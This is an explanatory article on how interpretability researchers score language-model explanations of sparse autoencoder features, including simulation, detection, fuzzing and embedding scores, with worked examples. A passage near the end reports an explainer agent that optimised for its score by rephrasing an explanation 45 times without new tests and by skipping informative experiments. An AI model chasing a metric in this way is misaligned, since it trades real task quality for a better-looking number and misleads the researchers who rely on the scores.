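# Measuring interpretability with text embeddings and other scores of feature explanations, and whether the measures are valid

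## What is measured: feature dictionaries, explanations and scores

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. In a language model, researchers study the activations, which are the lists of numbers the model computes for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. A common method breaks these activations into thousands or millions of components, called features, and has a second language model write a short explanation of each one. There are too many explanations to check by hand, so another model grades them. Researchers use the grades to say that one set of features is more interpretable than another, and whether such comparisons are valid depends on how the grades are produced.

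### Why break activations into features

Many single neurons, each of which is one number in the list, are poor units to explain because they are active on unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few of those things turn up at once.

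On that hypothesis, the units worth explaining are directions in activation space, and a feature dictionary is a set of these directions. With a good dictionary, researchers could watch for a particular feature while the model runs, or change the feature's value to change the model's behaviour predictably.

The usual tool for finding a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild its own input from a few active units out of many. In the version of Bricken and colleagues it computes

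$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation vector of $n$ numbers. The encoder matrix $W_e$ and the encoder bias $\mathbf{b}_e$ turn it into $m$ numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative one with zero. The result, $\mathbf{f}$, holds the activations of the $m$ features. The decoder matrix $W_d$ has one column per feature, and these columns, each of length 1, are the directions that make up the dictionary. The decoder bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ comes off before encoding and goes back on afterwards, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the loss

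$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1\Big)$$

over a set $X$ of activation vectors. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and the number $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes. Bricken and colleagues took a layer with $n = 512$ neurons, trained on 8 billion activation vectors, and made dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. Some later SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest feature activations for each token.

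One of the resulting features is active on Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The nearest neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Results like this make dictionaries attractive, but the loss only rewards accurate reconstruction from few features. A feature can help with that without making sense to anyone, so interpretability has to be measured separately.

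### How the scores arose

Researchers attempted such measurements before SAEs were applied to language models. In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) studied text embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They asked whether individual positions in these lists had their own meaning. For each position, they took the ten sentences with the highest values and averaged the similarity over all pairs. One of their similarity measures used word2vec, an early method for embedding single words, to calculate the distance between the words of two sentences. They then averaged over positions to get one score for the whole model.

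This measure does not require an explanation in words. On a set of image captions, random pairs of sentences scored −3.12, where higher means more alike. An ordinary dense model scored −3, and recoding it sparsely raised the score to −2.86. One position in another sparse model, whose top sentences all described something lying on something else, scored −2.32.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced written explanations. They had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the older model GPT-2 and then predict the neurons' activations from the explanations. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reported explanations for all 307,200 neurons. A little over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Polysemantic neurons were one suspected reason. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues applied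 much the same procedure to SAE features, using Anthropic's model Claude to write the explanations and predict the activations. The procedure did significantly better on features than on neurons.

### From activations to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the whole procedure, and its steps are typical. The first step is to run the model over a large body of text, in their case 10 million tokens, and record where each feature is active. This step misses some features. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, 30% were active no more than 200 times, and half of those were never active. On a text collection closer to the training data, the share that was never active fell to 1%.

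The researchers pick texts from these records to show to the explainer, the model that writes the explanation. Paulo and colleagues showed it 40 activating texts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. An explainer shown only the strongest activations tends to write a concise, narrow explanation that misses the weaker ones, while one shown examples from the whole range may write an explanation that is too broad. For a feature active on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", the explainer described these as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

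The explanation then goes to the scorer, usually also a language model, together with fresh texts and no activations. What happens next varies:

- For a simulation score, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the truth.
- For a detection score, it says whether the feature is active anywhere in a text.
- For a fuzzing score, it says whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones on which the feature is active.
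- An embedding score needs no judgement from a language model. It rests on how similar the embedding of the explanation is to the embedding of each text.

Finally, the researchers average the scores over features. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a way of training SAEs, averages over 128 features from each SAE, using 15 texts to explain each feature and 15 unseen ones to test the explanation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more careful design, with explanation texts and test texts drawn from separate sets of articles. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each write explanations and grade the other's. The paper averages separately over the 100 features whose removal does the most damage and over 100 random ones. Some of the non-activating texts are deliberately hard, because a similar feature is active on them.

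### The arithmetic

Four formulas account for most of the published numbers. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ by the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}.$$

The vectors (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) both have length 3 and their dot product is 8, so their cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. The vectors (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, 1) have dot product 0, so their cosine similarity is 0.

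Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the sum is the same. Pearson correlation compares true activations $a_i$ with predicted ones $p_i$, after subtracting the mean of each:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2}}.$$

Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 8, and the scorer predicts 0, 4, 0 and 8. Both means are 3, the numerator is 28 and the denominator is 44, so $r$ = 0.64.

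*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) points out that the correlation $r$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists after each is shifted to have mean zero. Doubling every prediction, or adding 1 to all of them, leaves $r$ unchanged, so a high $r$ shows that the predictions follow the right pattern but not that they are at the right level.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

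If three activating texts get ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two non-activating texts get 0.5 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one activating and one non-activating text. The activating text has the higher rating in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Balanced accuracy applies to plain yes-or-no answers. It is the mean of the share of activating texts that get a "yes" and the share of non-activating texts that get a "no".

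Balanced accuracy is the average of a scorer's accuracy on activating texts and its accuracy on non-activating texts. With 10 activating and 90 non-activating texts, a scorer that marks 8 of the activating texts and 9 of the non-activating texts as activating is right on 80% of the first group and 90% of the second, so its balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. A scorer that marks every text as non-activating is right on 90 of the 100 texts, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

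The second line is the reason for the balancing. In *C²R*, the judge model matched human answers 97.3% of the time, but its correlation with them was 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, one answer must have been much more common than the other, which made a high match rate easy to reach.

Scores also depend on the formula, so two papers may report different scores for equally good predictions. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a paper on SAEs for medical search, five medical experts read explanations and rated whether each feature would be active on a passage. Their averaged ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with the truth and an AUROC of 0.92, and they classified 27 of 30 passages correctly. Half of the passages activated the feature in question, and all three errors were missed activations, so the balanced accuracy is (12/15 + 15/15)/2 = 0.90.

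### Four things in one number

Oikarinen and colleagues write nearly all such scores in one form, which makes it easy to see what goes into them:

$$\text{score} = M\big(a_k(D),\,c_t(D)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the set of test texts, $a_k(D)$ are the activations of feature $k$ on them, $c_t(D)$ are the scorer's predictions from explanation $t$, and $M$ is one of the formulas above. For a given $M$, the score depends on the feature, the explanation, the scorer and the test texts, so a low score could be due to any of them.

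A low score can be due to the feature, the explainer or the scorer. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. Its detection score was 0.6, and a better description of its inputs might be hard to find. Larger explainers get higher scores on the same features. Paulo and colleagues also report that a smaller scorer gives lower scores, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives higher simulation scores than Llama 3.1 70B to the same explanations. In *C²R*, replacing GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5 as judge gave scores that correlated at 0.81 to 0.94 with the old ones. The two judges therefore mostly agree about which features score well, but a correlation doesn't show whether they give the same average scores.

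The choice of test examples can change an explanation's score. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a neuron in a vision model is active on pets, and the test set has pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the neuron is explained as "animals", a scorer that follows this explanation says "yes" to all six pictures, and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, no better than guessing. If pictures of three cars replace those of the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, the balanced accuracy rises to 1, although the neuron, the explanation and the scorer are unchanged. The way researchers cut and mark test texts can matter even more. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that on one public set of fuzzing tests, a rule that doesn't use the explanation outperforms the language models that use it.

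Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, take this mixing as a reason to leave explanations out of the measurement. They also object to the underlying assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that can be put briefly into words.

### Four claims from one number

People use the same score to support quite different claims. The most modest is that the explanation correctly describes which texts activate the feature. Bricken and colleagues check separately whether the supposed context is present when the feature is active (specificity) and whether the feature is active when the context is present (sensitivity). Their Arabic feature is specific when it is strongly active, with Arabic script accounting for 98% of the tokens, but that share falls to 25% where the feature is barely active. The feature is also not fully sensitive, because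 it is inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature is active instead.

An explanation can predict a feature's activations well even if the feature has several meanings. For example, an explanation that lists citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text would predict rather well the activations of the neuron that responds to all four, although that neuron is polysemantic. A low score doesn't show that a feature has several meanings either, because the feature may represent a single concept that people have no word for, as OpenAI noted of neurons.

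Researchers compare dictionaries by their average scores, because two dictionaries contain different features that can't be matched one by one. The average covers only features that are active often enough to test. Bricken and colleagues set aside 460 of the 4,096 features in their main dictionary because they were never or almost never active. The average also doesn't measure how much of the model the dictionary captures, so a dictionary could score well on every feature it has and still leave out a good deal. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reports that when GPT-4's activations were passed through an SAE, the model performed like one trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

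The strongest claim about a feature is that it has a causal effect in the model. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, test this by intervening on the neuron, separately from the claim that the neuron is active on a given concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared explanations and effects across whole dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs and ranked them by explanation score and by how well their features steer the model's output when amplified. The two rankings were only weakly related, with a rank agreement of 0.298, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. In a pair of SAEs, the one with the higher explanation score also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

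### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if it stays the same when arbitrary choices in the procedure change, such as the random sample of texts, and valid if it measures what people say it measures. Validity requires reliability, since a score that changes with every sample can hardly be measuring a fixed property of a feature. The reliability of these scores is already in doubt. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choices of text, sample, explainer and wording together change the scores more than the type of SAE does, yet many comparisons are between types of SAE.

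A score can be reliable without being valid. Chen's rule would give the same answers on the same tests every time, but because it ignores the explanation, its score would carry no information about any explanation. Establishing validity requires comparing the score with something independent of it. Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any metric they had, so one of them graded features and neurons blind, on a scale up to 14. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for intervals of a feature's activation range. Because the grading was slow, it covered only 162 features and neurons in total.

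## Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts activations

Grading explanations by hand is slow, so most researchers rely on a scorer's predictions of the feature's activations instead. Before this scoring, an explainer writes the explanation, which depends on the texts it is given.

### Writing the explanation

The simplest choice is to show the explainer the texts on which the feature is most active. The class notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe how OpenAI did this in 2023. The team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most, which worked better than random texts. But these texts are only a small part of what a feature responds to, and Paulo and colleagues give two examples in which the choice of texts has opposite effects.

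One of their features responds to the word "buffer". When the explainer was given only the strongest activations, it described something that separates or protects one thing from another. When it was given texts from the whole range of activations, its description also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. This broader explanation scored 0.95 for fuzzing and 0.93 for detection, against 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one. It is less elegant but probably more accurate, since the feature seems to respond to the letters "buff" as much as to the idea of a buffer.

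For a feature that responds to food, the explainer produced a better explanation from the strongest activations than from the whole range. The explanation from the strongest activations described food, eating and leftovers, and it scored 0.89 for both fuzzing and detection. The explanation from the whole range described prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. It scored 0.57 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, which is little better than guessing. The weaker activations had apparently obscured a pattern that was clear in the strong ones.

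Explanations written from texts at every level of activation scored slightly higher than those written from only the most strongly activating texts, with median scores of 0.77 against 0.73 for fuzzing and 0.74 against 0.72 for detection. The advantage is partly due to the test itself, because the test texts also came evenly from ten levels of activation. EleutherAI, the research group behind the software, wrote in a 2024 post on an earlier version that scores should rise when the explainer's texts resemble the test texts. Explanations from the strongest texts were better at ruling out non-activating texts but worse at recognising weak activations, a weakness that a test using only strong activations would miss.

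Researchers can also mix the two kinds of text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the explainer sees up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. Paulo and colleagues raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76 by showing the explainer 40 texts instead of 10, but 60 texts gave 0.75. Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not help, and EleutherAI found that it led to vaguer explanations.

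### Simulation

In simulation, the scorer usually predicts each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and researchers correlate its predictions with the true activations. The scorer can write out its predictions one token at a time, but this is slow. Researchers can instead run the scorer once over the whole text and read the probability it gives to each possible number at each position, but companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide those probabilities.

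Features activate rarely, so a handful of random texts may contain no activations. OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random texts and the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues describe this mixture as the standard in later work. Some researchers use only activating texts.

Both choices favour recall over precision. Recall is the share of the feature's real activations that the explanation predicts, and precision is the share of predicted activations that are real. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe an OpenAI neuron that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score, because it predicted all the real activations and the test contained too few other uses of "stop" to reveal its false predictions. Gao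 and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

Measuring precision properly requires running the scorer on a great many texts, which Gao and colleagues found too expensive with GPT-4. They tried a kind of explanation that takes less computation to test, a pattern of words with gaps. For each activating text, a program finds the shortest passage at the end that still activates the feature at half strength or more, then blanks out words to see which ones matter. A computer can search any amount of text for these patterns, so both precision and recall are easy to measure. For one feature, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, which means they were almost never wrong but missed nearly half of the activations. For another, precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.05. Such patterns can capture a phrase like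 "don't stop" but not a topic or a tone.

OpenAI also optimized directions in activation space for the simulation score, as Atkinson and Feucht describe. The team started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, then adjusted the direction to fit the predicted activations better. After several rounds, the directions from one layer scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. This is a legitimate way to look for explainable directions, but it means that a high score can come from fitting the feature to the explanation.

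### Detection, fuzzing and surprisal

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should mainly separate activating texts from non-activating ones. SAE features are inactive on nearly every token, so most of the variation in their activations is between "off" and "on", and the exact level matters less.

In detection, the scorer receives the explanation and five texts at a time, in random order and without marks, and answers 1 or 0 for each. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating texts per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. The score is the share of correct answers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses a variant in which the scorer answers yes or no, and an AUROC is calculated from the odds it gives to "yes".

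The scorer also gets a few worked examples, which can set a loose standard for what counts as a match. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, the explanation is about American football positions, specifically the tight end. In the sample answers, a text about tackles and guards counts as a match, but a text about a defensive end does not.

In fuzzing, some of the tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer says whether all the marked tokens fit the explanation. EleutherAI's original design took seven activating texts from each tenth of the range. Five of the seven had marks on the active tokens, and two had marks on randomly chosen inactive tokens. All 70 texts activate the feature, so the scorer has to judge the tokens and can't rely on the topic. EleutherAI reports that the scorer failed to recognise the wrongly marked texts. Chen found that the marks themselves can also reveal the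 answer.

Surprisal scoring asks the scorer no question. It uses a plain language model, one trained only to predict text, and measures whether the explanation makes a text easier to predict. For a text $s$ and an explanation $t$, the gain is

$$v(s)=\log p(s\mid t)-\log p(s\mid t_0),$$

where $t_0$ is the stock explanation "Various unrelated sentences". Subtracting the second term matters because some texts are easier to predict than others whatever the explanation. A good explanation should give larger gains on activating texts than on non-activating ones, and the score is the AUROC of the gains. Of all the scores that Paulo and colleagues compared, surprisal agreed least with the others.

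### One feature worked through

The differences are easiest to see on an invented feature that is active on "stop" only when "don't" comes just before it. Suppose that every word is one token and that there are four test texts:

- "Please don't stop now", with activation 8 on "stop"
- "They don't stop here", with activation 6 on "stop"
- "The bus stop closed", with no activation
- "We ate lunch outside", with no activation

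If the explanation is "the word *stop*", a sensible scorer predicts 10 on every "stop" and 0 elsewhere. On the two activating texts, the true activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0 and the predictions are 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 10, 0. The simulation score is the correlation between them, 105 / 106.4 = 0.99. The exact explanation, "*stop* after *don't*", leads to the same predictions on these texts and gets the same score, because the two explanations lead to different predictions only on the text with the bus stop.

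In detection, the scorer with the broad explanation classifies the first three texts as activating. It is right on both activating texts and one of the two non-activating texts, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75. For fuzzing, suppose each activating text appears twice, once with "stop" marked and once with "now" or "They" marked. The broad explanation is enough for the scorer to classify all four versions correctly.

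A vaguer explanation, "talk of carrying on without a break", describes the context but not the token. Detection is easy with this explanation. In fuzzing, the scorer has no reason to reject any of the four marks, so it accepts them all and scores 0.5. In simulation, suppose the scorer predicts 5 on every word from "don't" to the end of the sentence.

| Explanation | Simulation, activating texts | Simulation, all four texts | Detection | Fuzzing |
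|---|---|---|---|---|
| "*stop* after *don't*" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "the word *stop*" | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| "talk of carrying on without a break" | 0.33 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Surprisal scoring uses the same texts. If the broad explanation gives gains of 2.0 and 1.5 on the activating texts and 1.8 and −0.5 on the others, the activating text has the larger gain in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

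The broad explanation scored below 1.00 on detection only because one of the four texts was about a bus stop. If that text had been another sentence about lunch, the broad explanation would have scored 1.00.

Real features show the same split between token and context. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose explanation was, roughly, verbs that link a subject to further information in a formal tone. The explanation scored 0.90 for fuzzing but 0.43 for detection, which is worse than guessing. The feature is active on phrases such as "is needed" in a sentence about software. When the phrase was marked, the scorer classified it as fitting the explanation. Without the marks, it rejected sentences of this kind and accepted others in which the feature was inactive. Such verbs are common, and the explanation was too vague about the contexts in which they activate the feature.

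Simulation and fuzzing can give very different scores, even though both test explanations at the level of tokens. An explanation about web addresses that contain query parameters scored 0.97 for fuzzing and 0.19 for simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell marked addresses from other marked text, but in simulation it had to work out which parts of a long address activate the feature.

### Costs and the choice of models

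Simulation is also much more expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost in dollars of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 588 | 5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 676 | 6,200 |
| Simulation, whole text at once | 104,900 | 3,600 | 31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 18,700 | 219,100 |

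An embedding score for the same number of features would cost about 50 dollars. These prices are out of date, but the ratios between them depend mostly on how many tokens each method needs. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing explanations for a million features at 200 dollars, while detection on a million features would cost nearly 6,000 dollars even with the cheaper scorer. These costs explain why researchers who want to score whole dictionaries have largely moved from simulation to detection and fuzzing.

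The benefit of a larger explainer levels off. With Llama 3.1 8B as explainer, the median scores were 0.70 for both fuzzing and detection. The 70B version scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.75 on both. A human who explained 100 features scored 0.75 and 0.74. On simulation, the human did better than the models, with 0.36 against 0.29 for Llama 70B and 0.30 for Claude.

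A weak scorer lowers scores as much as a weak explainer does. When Llama 8B graded the explanations instead of Llama 70B, the medians again fell to 0.70 on both tests. But a larger scorer doesn't raise every score. Claude had higher simulation scores than Llama 70B (0.33 against 0.29) but slightly lower detection scores (0.72 against 0.74).

Shifts of this size matter when researchers compare dictionaries. For Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found median scores of 0.76 and 0.74 for a dictionary of about 131,000 features, and 0.73 and 0.70 for one of about 16,000. That gap is no larger than the effect of changing the scorer, so scores from papers that used different scorers are not comparable. The gap between features and neurons is more robust. Neurons scored 0.62 and 0.59, even when Paulo and colleagues kept only the 32 most active on each token to make them as sparse as features.

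### How SAEBench ranks dictionaries

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of detection as one of eight measures for comparing SAEs. The benchmark has become a common source of interpretability scores. Wang and colleagues used it to rank their 90 SAEs and describe the steps in detail.

For each feature, a program cuts three kinds of 21-token windows from a body of text. The first kind is centred on the feature's strongest activations, the second is sampled at random from the remaining activations, with stronger ones more likely to be picked, and the third is random text. GPT-4o mini receives 10 windows of the first kind and 5 of the second, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short explanation. It then receives the explanation and 14 new windows without marks (two of the first kind, two of the second and ten of the third) and lists those it predicts will activate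 the feature. A window counts as activating if the feature's activation on any token in it exceeds 1% of the feature's highest recorded activation.

The feature's score is the fraction of correct answers, which makes the scale misleading. If none of the ten random windows activates the feature, a scorer that always answers "none" gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71. An explanation that only helps the scorer recognise the two strongest windows raises the score to 12 out of 14, or 0.86. The balanced accuracies for the same answers would be 0.50 and 0.75. A score of 0.86 therefore looks better than it is, and nearly all meaningful differences between explanations fall between 0.71 and 1.

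Karvonen and colleagues average the scores of 1,000 features per SAE, leaving out features that are never active, which takes about nine minutes per SAE. They scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that the average generally rises as the dictionary grows from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. They read this as a sign that features in larger dictionaries are more interpretable. Some of the rise may come from the test itself, because features in larger dictionaries tend to be more specific, which makes them easier to tell apart from random text.

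Scores on other measures in the benchmark got worse as dictionaries grew. One of these measures is absorption, in which a feature has arbitrary gaps because other features activate in its place. A feature for words that start with S might be active on 95% of them and inactive on the rest for no apparent reason. The explanation "words starting with S" would still do well in detection, since the four activating windows are unlikely to include a gap and the ten random windows rarely centre on one. Karvonen and colleagues also note that automated interpretability scores have often failed to distinguish between SAE designs, which is the comparison many researchers want to make.

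### An agent, a standard pipeline and human experts

In most of this work, language models both write the explanations and grade them, which *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls a self-referential loop. *DECODE* runs three explainers and three scoring methods on each feature and shows where they agree and disagree, to help a person judge whether a low score is due to the feature or the explainer.

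People can write the explanations or take the scorer's place. In *Explanations that Transfer*, medical experts acted as scorers and predicted activations well, but the 30 features they judged came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores. This shows that people can use the best explanations, but it's still unclear whether they can use ordinary ones.

In a 2026 comparison, Parkhamchuk and Payne replaced the explainer. They first read 50 explanations from Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, for an SAE with about 16,000 features on the model Gemma 2 2B. They judged 19 of them faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and another seven described the input although the feature seemed to be about what the model would write next. Two were wrong, including one that described "short substrings" when the feature responds to tokens ending in "u". Three were too hard to read.

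To fix these faults, they built an agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps. It could write test sentences and see whether they activated the feature, look at weak activations, amplify the feature to see what the model then wrote, and score its own drafts. They also asked interpretability researchers to explain features with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the explanations for both Delphi and the agent, and scored all three sets. On the 27 features that all three explained, the mean scores were:

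| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The agent roughly matched Delphi and cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, which would be $39,000 to $170,000 for 100,000 features. The experts scored far lower on detection and fuzzing, and had the best explanation for only one of the 27 features.

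Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence of a ceiling. In their view, many features have no clean meaning that fits in a sentence, so no explainer could score much higher. Some of their results fit this view. The best explanations averaged 91.6% for features where a single token accounts for at least half of the activation, but 76.7% for features where no token accounts for even a tenth.

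However, the experts' scores are poor evidence for a ceiling, because Delphi scored far higher on the same features. Parkhamchuk and Payne also report that a simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several styles of explanation and keeping whichever scored highest. Delphi and the agent had therefore not reached the ceiling, if there is one.

The experts' results are more informative about the scorer. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was just "so far", and it scored 97.5% for detection. The expert noticed that the feature also responds to "thus far" and to the "to" in "to date", and included this in an explanation that scored 59%. Any text with "so far" fits both explanations, and random texts seldom contain "thus far" or "to date". A scorer that applied both explanations correctly would give almost the same answers for each, so most of the gap probably comes from how the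 scorer handled the longer wording. Parkhamchuk and Payne likewise suspect that qualifications lead the scorer to make mistakes.

Another feature seems to predict that the next word will relate to applications. An expert's explanation saying this scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Here the scorer may have understood the expert's explanation correctly. Detection tests how well an explanation identifies the texts that activate a feature, and even a true description of what the model will write next helps little with that. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind.

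Human-written explanations don't always score low. The person who explained features for Paulo and colleagues did as well as the best models. Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts may have scored low because they tried to cover edge cases, mark out boundaries and mention effects on the output, none of which the scorer rewarded. Their study used only 27 features, one scorer and a small group of experts, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

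The agent's behaviour also supports this. It rarely amplified features because doing so didn't raise its scores, even though amplification was the best way to find features concerned with output. On one feature it rephrased its explanation 45 times in a row, trying for a 2% gain, without running any new tests. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its explanations came to resemble Delphi's.

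Agents look better under scores other than predictive accuracy. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts with four candidate explanations, writes a sentence to test each, and keeps, revises or rejects them according to the activations. According to a standard explanation, one feature responded to contractions with "n't". The agent found that "won't" and "don't" had no effect, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". Han and colleagues measured how well the explanations predicted activations on new texts, and how often a text written from the explanation activated the feature. In the last layer they tested of the model GPT-OSS-20B, the agent raised the success rate of written texts from 0.12 to 0.67, but predictive accuracy only from 0.52 to 0.68. The predictive gain was even smaller in most other layers and models. Each figure comes from only ten features.

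The gain is larger on the task that the agent practises as it works. Scoring an explanation by writing texts from it also favours narrow explanations, which is the opposite of simulation's bias. For the "stop" feature of OpenAI's neurons, an explanation that mentioned only "don't stop" would produce activating texts every time but miss "can't stop".

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, try to correct for this by testing both texts that fit the explanation, which should activate the feature, and near misses, which should not. If the explanation is too broad, some texts that fit it won't activate the feature, and if it is too narrow, some near misses will. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, which is low if either rate is low. On 100 features, their agent scored 91.4%, against 78.3% for the agent of Han and colleagues. The first drafts from Liu and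 Li's agent had scored 82.1%, so about 70% of its lead came from revising explanations against the same measures that produced the final score.

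## Scoring by text embeddings: explanations against texts, and texts against each other

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all require a language model to read the explanation and make predictions from it, which costs money and adds the model's mistakes to the score. An embedding score instead uses a much smaller embedding model and simple arithmetic on the embeddings. The same arithmetic can compare the activating texts with each other, so researchers can also measure whether a feature responds to one kind of thing without needing an explanation.

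### The explanation as a search query

Paulo and colleagues treat scoring as a search problem. Many search engines embed a query and rank documents by how similar their embeddings are to it. If an explanation is good, a search for it should put the feature's activating texts ahead of other texts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Embed a set of activating texts and a set of randomly chosen non-activating ones.
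2. Put the explanation into a query that asks for sentences that could be related to it, and embed the query.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the query and each text.
4. Compute the AUROC of these similarities, which is the score.

Suppose three activating texts have similarities of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.41 to the query, and three non-activating texts have 0.50, 0.38 and 0.30. Pairing each activating text with each non-activating text gives nine pairs. The activating text has the higher similarity in eight of them, all except 0.41 against 0.50, so the score is 8/9, or 0.89.

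The AUROC depends only on the order of the similarities. In this example, the activating texts are on average 0.13 more similar to the query than the other texts. If another embedding model shrank all the differences between the six similarities to a tenth of their size, that gap would be 0.013, but the AUROC would still be 0.89.

Paulo and colleagues used an embedding model with 400 million parameters, compared with 70 billion for their usual scorer. A model with 7 billion parameters didn't improve the scores significantly, although they think the question needs more study. The method is cheap because the model is small and scoring a feature on 100 texts takes only about 4,000 tokens.

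The median embedding score was 0.67 or 0.69, depending on the text collection, compared with 0.51 for random explanations. But the two groups overlapped in a typical run, where a quarter of the real explanations scored 0.57 or less and a quarter of the random ones scored 0.57 or more. Fuzzing separated the groups far better, since three quarters of the real explanations scored at least 0.67 and three quarters of the random ones scored at most 0.57. Embedding scores can therefore show that a large set of explanations is better than random, but a middling score is weak evidence about any one explanation.

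Scoring with embeddings instead of fuzzing can also reverse the ranking of two ways of writing explanations. Explanations written from only the strongest activations did worse on fuzzing than those written from the whole activation range, but their median embedding score was slightly higher (0.70 against 0.68).

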